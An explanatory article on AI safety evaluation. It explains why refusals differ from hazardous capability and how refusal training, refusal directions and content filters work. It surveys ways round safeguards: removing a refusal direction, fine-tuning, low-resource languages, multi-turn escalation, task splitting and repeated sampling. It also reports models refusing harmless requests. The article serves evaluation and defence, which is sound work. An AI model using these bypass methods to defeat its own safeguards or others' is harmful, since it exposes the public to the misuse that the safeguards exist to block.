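# Bypassing refusals in language models, and why hazardous capability is measured before refusal

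## Refusal, content filters and capability: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of what the models learn could help a person do serious harm, such as writing malicious software or fixing a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. Developers train the models to refuse requests for such help and add filters that block more of them, but people have found ways around both. A model's refusals are therefore poor evidence of what it could help someone do, so developers and government institutes try to measure hazardous capability separately, with the refusals removed or bypassed.

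Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their attempt to grow a dangerous respiratory virus keeps failing, and asks what to change. The model is capable of helping if it can correctly diagnose a fault that this person could not have diagnosed alone. Whether it does help also depends on whether it refuses, which can vary with the person asking, the wording of the request and the product. A weak model may answer at once but do little damage because it gets the biology wrong, while a strong model may refuse even though it could have found the fault in seconds. Anyone who judged the two models by their replies alone would wrongly rank the weak one as more dangerous.

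A model's capability is what it can do when it is trying and nothing blocks it. A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines to help, as it learned to do in training. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the model declines. It depends on the set, so the same model can have a very high rate on one list of questions and a low rate on another. Uplift is how much more someone can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. A model that recites a virology textbook has some capability in virology but gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook.

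The usual source for the distinction between capability and propensity is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes. It proposed one family of tests for whether a model has dangerous capabilities and another, called "alignment evaluations", for whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. The second family includes testing whether a model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities, so the paper treats refusal as a matter of propensity, along with behaviour such as resisting being shut down. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead uses a model that obediently helps a malicious user as its example of a system that is dangerous without being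 misaligned. The two papers use the word "alignment" differently, but both treat capability as a separate matter.

Shevlane and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it. Refusals are considered only afterwards, when the developer decides what protection the model needs. The safety frameworks that developers have since published follow roughly this order, as described in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Developers use capability tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of hazardous capability at which stronger protection becomes obligatory.

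### Where refusals come from

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The first and longest stage of training adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model will continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them, and programmers do not write refusal into it as an explicit rule.

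Those habits come from post-training, which usually has two parts. In supervised training, the developer shows the model example conversations with the desired kind of response and adjusts its parameters to make such responses more probable. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The grader may be a person, or a second model that has learned from people's ratings or applies a written policy. A response scores well if it declines the question about the virus or answers a student who asks how vaccines work. Declining the student's question lowers the score, because developers consider it overrefusal. The model infers from such cases which requests to refuse and which to answer.

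OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its July 2026 models, describes some of the safety training material. For biology, OpenAI used real user traffic, artificial examples and mixtures of the two, developed from scenarios of how someone might make a weapon. It then added examples where earlier models had answered too much or refused too much. The new models are also reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and OpenAI says this helps them follow its policies and resist attempts to get round them.

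Refusal training changes which response the model is likely to give to a certain kind of request. It is not designed to delete what the model learned earlier about viruses.

### What happens to a request

Companies that offer powerful models to the public seldom rely on refusals alone. They also use content filters, which are separate systems that inspect prompts, outputs or the model's internal activity and block some of them. These filters are usually classifiers, smaller models that sort material into categories. The details differ between companies, but the question about the virus would go through roughly the following steps.

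Whether a request is answered may depend partly on the account that sent it, because some developers let vetted laboratories ask for things they withhold from everyone else. An input check then examines the message together with the conversation before it. Checking every message carefully takes money and time, so a fast classifier may first decide only whether the subject is biology, and pass what it flags to a slower system that judges how dangerous the request is. If the check blocks the request, the main model may never answer it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company notifies the user of a block and sends the request to an older model instead.

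If the request gets through, the model may refuse, as it was trained to do, or give a general answer that leaves out the useful part. If it starts to provide that part, an output check examines either the text as it appears or the model's internal activity as it writes, and can cut the answer off.

In account monitoring, automated systems and sometimes people look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the company may restrict or ban an account that shows them. This helps because a single answer is rarely enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to produce a biological weapon would have to return repeatedly with specific problems, and that frequent refusals and occasional bans would therefore slow them down even if they got some answers.

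The trained refusals, content filters, access rules, monitoring and bans together make up the model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI describe broadly the same safeguards for their 2026 models.

When a request fails, the user may not be able to tell whether the model declined it or a classifier blocked it. Anthropic notes that users experience its over-cautious classifiers as a model refusing reasonable requests. Some researchers use one word for both. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) count any uninformative reply as a refusal, whether it comes from the model's own parameters or from a classifier in front of it. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, but it obscures a difference that matters for testing. An operator can switch off a filter without changing the model, whereas a trained refusal is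 part of the same parameters as everything else the model has learned.

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The two products share an underlying model and its capabilities, but they have different safeguards, which determine how much of that capability a user can reach.

### Ways around

A bypass is any way of getting help that the safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through prompts alone, with the user phrasing or arranging the request so that the model complies and the filters let it pass. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, which is harmless in a discussion of chatbots. But some bypasses involve no clever prompting. Bowen and colleagues list two, retraining a model through the customization services that some companies sell and stealing its parameters.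 A filter on the company's servers may catch a jailbreak, but it can't block requests to a stolen copy run elsewhere.

Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most prohibited requests in a domain without being redesigned for each. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort would rise steeply if the attacker had to invent a new trick for each one. A universal jailbreak avoids that extra effort because the attacker can reuse it throughout.

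### Three tests

Three different measurements go under the name of safety testing, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

A capability test measures what the model can do. The testers give it problems that a would-be attacker would get stuck on and compare its score with that of human experts. For example, OpenAI uses a set of 350 virology questions, each of which describes a laboratory situation and has the model pick the true statements about it from a list. To find out what the model can do when nothing blocks it, the testers turn off the content filters and try to remove the refusals as well, often by using a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained or altered not to refuse. They also try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by using better prompts, tools, more computation or extra training.

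A high score is strong evidence of capability, provided that the questions had not leaked into the training data. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the way to draw it out. OpenAI therefore describes its results in the July card as a lower bound on what its models can do. In an August 2026 update, it instead writes that it tests capability at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The two descriptions are consistent if the update means only the best score among the available settings, but the July wording is safer because someone outside the company may elicit more than its testers did. A capability test also cannot establish that an ordinary customer could get the help, or that the help would be enough, since someone with correct advice about a virus may still lack a laboratory.

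A refusal test measures what a model does when people simply ask. Testers give it a list of prohibited requests in plain words and count how often it declines, and they add harmless requests to catch overrefusal. OpenAI runs these tests without the surrounding filters to see the trained behaviour by itself, and the August update adds that it uses the lowest reasoning settings because most usage happens there. OpenAI measures capability at the highest settings, also for good reason, so the two sets of numbers describe the model in different conditions and are not directly comparable. Its refusal score is close to a refusal rate on plain requests but not quite one, because it counts every response that is not unsafe, including harmless partial answers, and because the biology set includes prompts from people who were trying to break the model.

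Such a test helps predict how a model will respond to people who are careless, curious, or malicious but quick to give up. Developers can also use it to check whether a new model does worse than the last one. It reveals almost nothing about the model's capability. A poor result also doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues point out that a model without dangerous capabilities may be fit for release even if it rarely refuses.

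Red-teaming tests safeguards against a determined attacker. Skilled people or automated systems try to get prohibited help by any means they can devise, changing their approach each time it fails. They may attack the model alone or the whole system with its filters in place, and OpenAI does both. A successful attack shows the developer that there is a way through, which it can try to close, but a failed one shows only that these attackers did not find one with the time and access they had. Bowen and colleagues conclude that red-teaming results, too, give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause, since new methods keep appearing. A jailbreak may also produce a confident answer to the question about the virus, but only a capability test can indicate whether that answer is likely to be any good.

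Published results often label models "pre-mitigation" or "post-mitigation". Bowen and colleagues take the first term from the system card for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, where the company compared versions of the model before and after safety measures. In their sense, a pre-mitigation model refuses nothing, while a post-mitigation model has been through safety training or sits behind filters. They note that, despite the name, there may be no earlier pre-mitigation stage that the developer could go back to and test, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. Somebody then has to build a helpful-only model on purpose. Companies have also used looser terms, such as "low-refusal" for a version of the Claude 3 and 3.5 models that Anthropic tested. Bowen and colleagues object that nobody outside the company could tell how often that version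 still refused.

The term "post-mitigation" has a different weakness, because it covers both the refusal test and the attacker test. A good post-mitigation result may mean that the model declined a list of plain questions, or that a team of specialists tried for a month to break the system and failed. A reader cannot tell from the label which test was run.

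## How trained refusals work and why they fail

Refusal training removes little of what a model already knows, and the refusals it produces can fail in several ways. Researchers usually start from explanations developed in 2023 and 2024. The models behind that work are now obsolete, but later research has mostly built on those explanations.

### Two early explanations

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, which *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls "competing objectives". The model can then decline only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing very unlikely text. Training has penalised the model for doing either, and the two penalties together may outweigh the penalty for giving dangerous help.

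Its other explanation is mismatched generalisation. The text a model first learns from is far larger and more varied than the set of examples used in safety training. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never included, and answer it even though it would have refused the same request in plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing attacks based on them. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The effect disappeared when the researchers altered the part of a prompt meant to create the conflict, which supports the theory better than the success rate alone. They counted any on-topic reply as a success without checking whether it was correct, so the figure measures how often the models failed to refuse and is only weak evidence that their replies were useful.

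They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. A more capable model can also understand more kinds of unusual input, so safety training has more to cover.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied which part of a reply refusal training affects. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. The team gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. More than 96% of each model's replies began with one of a couple of stock phrases expressing apology or inability.

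Those few words accounted for much of the models' apparent safety. The researchers took the base versions of the same models, which had had no refusal training, and made them start every reply with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of instructions that drew a harmful answer from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to provide the help, and a model learns that pattern from ordinary text prediction. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening of its replies.

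To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to the base model and the trained one. At each position they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_trained(v) × log [ P_trained(v) / P_base(v) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v. D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ. D was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, where the trained model's predictions were similar to those of the model that had never learned to refuse.

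Refusal training probably affects mainly the start of a reply because models get few examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. Example conversations hardly ever include a reply that starts to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores only what the model itself writes, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at stopping halfway. Anything that changes the opening, including chance, can then get the model past the point where its training has most effect. In the paper's tests, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the model was given more of a harmful answer to continue. Fine-tuning that removes refusals also changes the first few tokens most.

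Developers can train refusals to continue further into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and these models often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply by 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness, which deeper training could build on, grow clearer the further it gets into a harmful reply, although they are hard to read from the words of the reply alone.

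Safety training can also start much earlier, during pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describe the usual methods as reshaping surface behaviour after the main training is over. They instead trained a small model of 1.7 billion parameters on text that included refusals and harmful passages rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger. With ordinary sampling, the versions that were safest before any post-training were trained only on safe text at first, with this material added after 20% or 60% of training. The least safe were trained only on safe text throughout, so in a model this small, at least, keeping harmful material out of training was less effective than teaching the model how to respond to it.

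All of this assumes that a model which refuses a question still knows the answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, checked this with WMDP, a standard set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in its usual form and as an open question without the options. Llama refused some of the open questions most of the time, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. It also chose the right option about as often on the questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

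Refusal therefore did not indicate whether Llama had the knowledge. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that knowledge survives refusal training, but weaker evidence of how much of it someone could use, because picking one of four options is easier than explaining a procedure and models can sometimes guess the answer from the options alone.

### Refusal inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a particular behaviour.

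Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal. They ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged its activations over each set. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

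"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers identified a direction, r, in each model's activations. When they removed the activations' component along r, the models answered harmful instructions that they normally refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments require access to a model's internals, so someone with only a chat window cannot repeat them.

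Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal training changes what a model knows about chemistry, since undoing the training should then have affected that knowledge too.

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent the harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by how harmful the request was, while activations at the formatting markers just after it clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match, so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

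The single direction now looks more like a convenient way to control refusal than a full description of it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests the model lacks the means to fulfil and of questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0.

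Yet in all three models they tested, pushing the activations along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. But after the researchers removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

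Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, looked only at refusals of harmful requests and still found more than one dimension. The workshop paper covers four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models. Removing one direction made the smallest model answer most harmful requests, but the 8-billion-parameter model answered only about 20% of them. Removing five directions raised that to 73%.

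Winninger attributes this to size, but size cannot be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues bypassed refusals with one direction in far larger models, and in Winninger's own tests an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 77% of the requests with one direction removed. Newer training methods may spread refusal over more dimensions, but nobody has shown this. The largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, answered fewer than 20% of the requests even with five directions removed, and it also did worse on a general knowledge test, which Winninger could not explain. Winninger acknowledges that other models graded the answers and that changing their instructions could change the scores.

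These studies concern the decision to refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined what produces the harmful answer when a model doesn't refuse. In three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, they set to zero parameters that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They needed to zero only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion parameters in the smallest model.

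The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the replies to harmful requests were often incoherent. The altered models largely kept their general abilities, though they followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless requests. Parameters identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same parameters.

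That machinery is separate from the knowledge itself. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was harmful, and a little training on harmful examples restored most of their ability to answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a gate that safety training builds in front of capabilities it doesn't modify. But they also found that harmful answers were much more clearly separated from ordinary abilities in models that had been through safety training, so the training evidently changes how those capabilities are organised, though it doesn't remove the knowledge.

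The refusal direction also helps explain why models answer multiple-choice questions so readily. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 on questions it usually refused in open form. On the multiple-choice versions it was about 0.035, close to the value for harmless requests. Llama's choice of letter formed about halfway through its layers, and refusal did not develop. When they disabled the components that carried this choice, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The effect was small, but disabling other components at random had almost none. The evidence from Qwen was weaker.

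### When the model can act

Many models can now use tools, which are functions that let them search a database, change a file or send a message. A refusal then has to prevent an action as well as text. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with and without tools in eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the same harmful requests, first in conversation and then with the relevant tools and an instruction to use them.

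All eight models refused less often when they could act than in conversation, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B the smallest, from 93.5% to 78.0%. Their conversational scores are nearly the same, so someone comparing only those scores could not have known that Llama-3.1-8B carried out most of the harmful requests when it could act.

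The researchers then looked for the step that caused the drop. Telling the models that they were agents had little consistent effect. Showing them the tools while asking for a reply in ordinary prose, before any instruction to act, accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, depending on the model.

A measure of harmfulness inside the model, derived from conversations, still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with accuracy scores from 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But among requests that this measure rated equally harmful, the models were much less likely to refuse when tools were present. Refusal seemed to require a stronger internal signal of harm in the tool setting than in conversation.

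Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted tool calls in one setting and used another model to judge the replies in the other, and the wording of the requests differed slightly. They also switched off the models' written reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting. They could not tell which stage of training causes the gap.

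### The main kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks belong to a few general classes. In one, the user exploits competing objectives by disguising the request's purpose as legitimate; *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an educational enquiry. Unfamiliar encodings and languages exploit mismatched generalisation, because the model can read the request but its safety training included few like it. Gradual escalation over many turns exploits the model's tendency to continue a conversation as it has gone so far, when no single message is much worse than the last. A user can also split a task into harmless-looking parts and assemble the answers elsewhere, because the model has no access to anything outside the conversation.

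Better refusal training can help with some of these bypasses more than others. A developer can add more languages to the training examples, but when a harmful task is split into parts, each part may be a question the model ought to answer. Refusing them all would also deny answers to the many people who ask for honest reasons.

Experiments in unfamiliar languages also show in more detail how mismatched generalisation works. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, grouped by the amount of training text available. When harmful requests were simply machine-translated, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of them in the best-supported languages and over 70% in the less-supported ones. In all but the least-supported languages, a simple classifier could still detect from the models' activations that a request was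 harmful. When the models failed to refuse, it was usually because this signal did not push the activations far enough along the refusal direction.

So the models often generalised what they had learned about harm to another language, but not the refusal. The compliance figures count every coherent reply that was not a refusal, however bad the advice. A model that refuses poorly in a language may also explain biology poorly in it.

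### Why a low failure rate is not enough

A refusal rate on plain requests leaves out the jailbreaks, and it can mislead even about someone who uses none. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may meet with a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

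1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model declines 99% of the time, someone who tries 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of getting at least one answer. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A short refusal test may not detect the problem, since the same model would decline all of 100 test requests about 37% of the time.

Experiments show the same general pattern. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, at ordinary settings, harmful prompts with no jailbreak added rarely succeeded in a single attempt but succeeded substantially more often over 100 repetitions. The size of the increase depended on how the replies were judged. Judges' mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as the model's failures do. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, over 100 attempts it would report a false success for about 63% of requests.

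The formula also wrongly assumes that p is the same for every request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimated the probability separately for each query and found many where it was below 1% but above zero. Much of the overall risk came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. In the extreme case, a model might always answer one request in a hundred and never answer the other 99. Its average failure rate would be 1%, but making the same request 200 times would give the same result as making it once.

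*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by drawing each request's probability from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance of at least one success in n attempts then becomes

1 − B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average probability for one attempt is still 1%, but the chance of success within 200 attempts works out at 67%. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 the average is again 1%, most requests are close to hopeless, and the chance falls to about 27%. The figure of 87% is therefore right for a request whose own probability is 1%, and too high as an average over a varied list with a mean of 1%.

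Attempts can fail to be independent for other reasons. If the operator removes the randomness from the model's replies, repeating a question will usually produce the same refusal and won't raise the chance of success. A person who learns from each refusal and changes the request does better than the formula predicts, because p rises as they go. Account bans lower the chance of success by limiting n. If a company closes an account after ten refused requests, the chance of success at p = 1% is a little under 10% until the person opens another account.

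## Content filters: how they work and what it costs to get past them

Refusal training does not stop every harmful request, so companies use content filters to catch some of what gets through. Filters also miss some harmful material, and they block some people who have honest reasons for asking. Making a filter stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second. Recall is the share of harmful material that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless material that it flags.

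### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 family consists of the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI protects all three against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with several safeguards that act at different times.

OpenAI tested Sol's own refusals in biology with the filters off. Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of the most severe requests, slightly more than the 4.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3%, so it was much less likely to turn away a legitimate biologist.

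Suppose someone gets Sol to start explaining why a virus experiment failed. Activation classifiers monitor Sol's internal activations as it writes, looking for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. If they detect one, the system stops showing new text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model. It uses them only on Sol and Terra.

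Two more filters cover every conversation on all three models. A fast topic classifier passes anything about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to match content to a list of threat categories. The reasoner blocks answers in the high-risk categories and also reviews the conversations that the activation classifiers flag.

OpenAI deliberately makes these filters stricter than the model. They block some help that has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, even when Sol's training would allow an answer. Vetted laboratories and security researchers can apply for looser limits, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks their most dangerous requests.

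Account enforcement works over a longer period. Short of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can apply stricter filters to it or withdraw its access to the sensitive capabilities. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier and safety reasoner together had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test sets combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour rare in real traffic. Specialists in the two fields checked the examples.

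OpenAI made these sets difficult on purpose, so the results do not mean that one in five dangerous cybersecurity requests gets through in ordinary use. They also don't predict how often a determined attacker would succeed. The recall figures are hard to judge because OpenAI published them without a false-positive rate for the same test, and a filter that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

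The same problem affects OpenAI's statement that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the additional blocked activity may be misuse, and some may be ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### When two layers miss the same things

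Companies often defend layered safeguards by saying that an attacker has to beat every layer. How much a second layer adds depends on which requests it misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, so 1% gets past both. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, 5% gets past both. If both miss the same requests, the figure stays at 10%.

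Two filters are unlikely to fail completely independently of each other. A request in an obscure language may confuse both, and classifiers trained on the same examples tend to share weaknesses. OpenAI trained Sol's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

OpenAI's figures suggest that filters' failures can be far from independent. OpenAI reported recall of 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers in biology, and 74.9% and 79.8% in cybersecurity. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have missed 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%) and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. The reported overall figures imply that they missed 5.2% and 19.4%.

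This comparison assumes that both checks ran on the same conversations and that a flag from either one counted as a catch. If so, the answer check alone would have caught nearly as much in cybersecurity as both together. That would not be surprising, since the same kind of monitor examines both prompts and answers.

When one filter decides what the next one examines, their catch rates multiply, which lowers the combined rate. If a topic classifier passes on 98% of harmful messages and a safety reasoner catches 95% of those, the pair catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. A lightweight first stage saves a great deal of computing, but anything it doesn't pass on gets no further check, so developers give it a low threshold for flagging.

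### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes filters built from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

A helpful-only model then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The team translated and rephrased these, rewrote some as jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, whether the complete text will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training examples.

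The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report initially looked like a success, but the classifier had flagged the answer and a software fault then let up to 128 more tokens through.

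The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, which refused many more harmless requests than the team's next version. The later version covered chemical weapons, and a model protected by it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing.

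Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed these weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the team looked for ways to reduce the compute required.

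The team first put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, which then received only about 10% of traffic. They later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. The model already produces those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

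In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In tests on earlier jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier together performed much better than either alone, and better than two classifiers together. The predictions of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, which supports combining different kinds of layer.

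The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
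| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and convincing, but the improvement in security is less certain because the evidence for it includes very few vulnerabilities. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find the one vulnerability, and none of their attacks got answers to all eight questions.

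The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%. The table gives a fairer comparison, because the team's own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop is much smaller than those two figures suggest.

Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Participants in the paid programme found no attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

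### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 requests in every million are harmful, and that a filter has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

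precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms) = 9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

Only about one alarm in 557 is real. If the company banned accounts after a single alarm, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 50 false ones then remain, so roughly one in seven is real, but the system now catches only 81% of the harmful requests. The drop in false alarms is one reason to put a slow, careful classifier behind a fast one, and to look for a pattern of behaviour before banning anyone.

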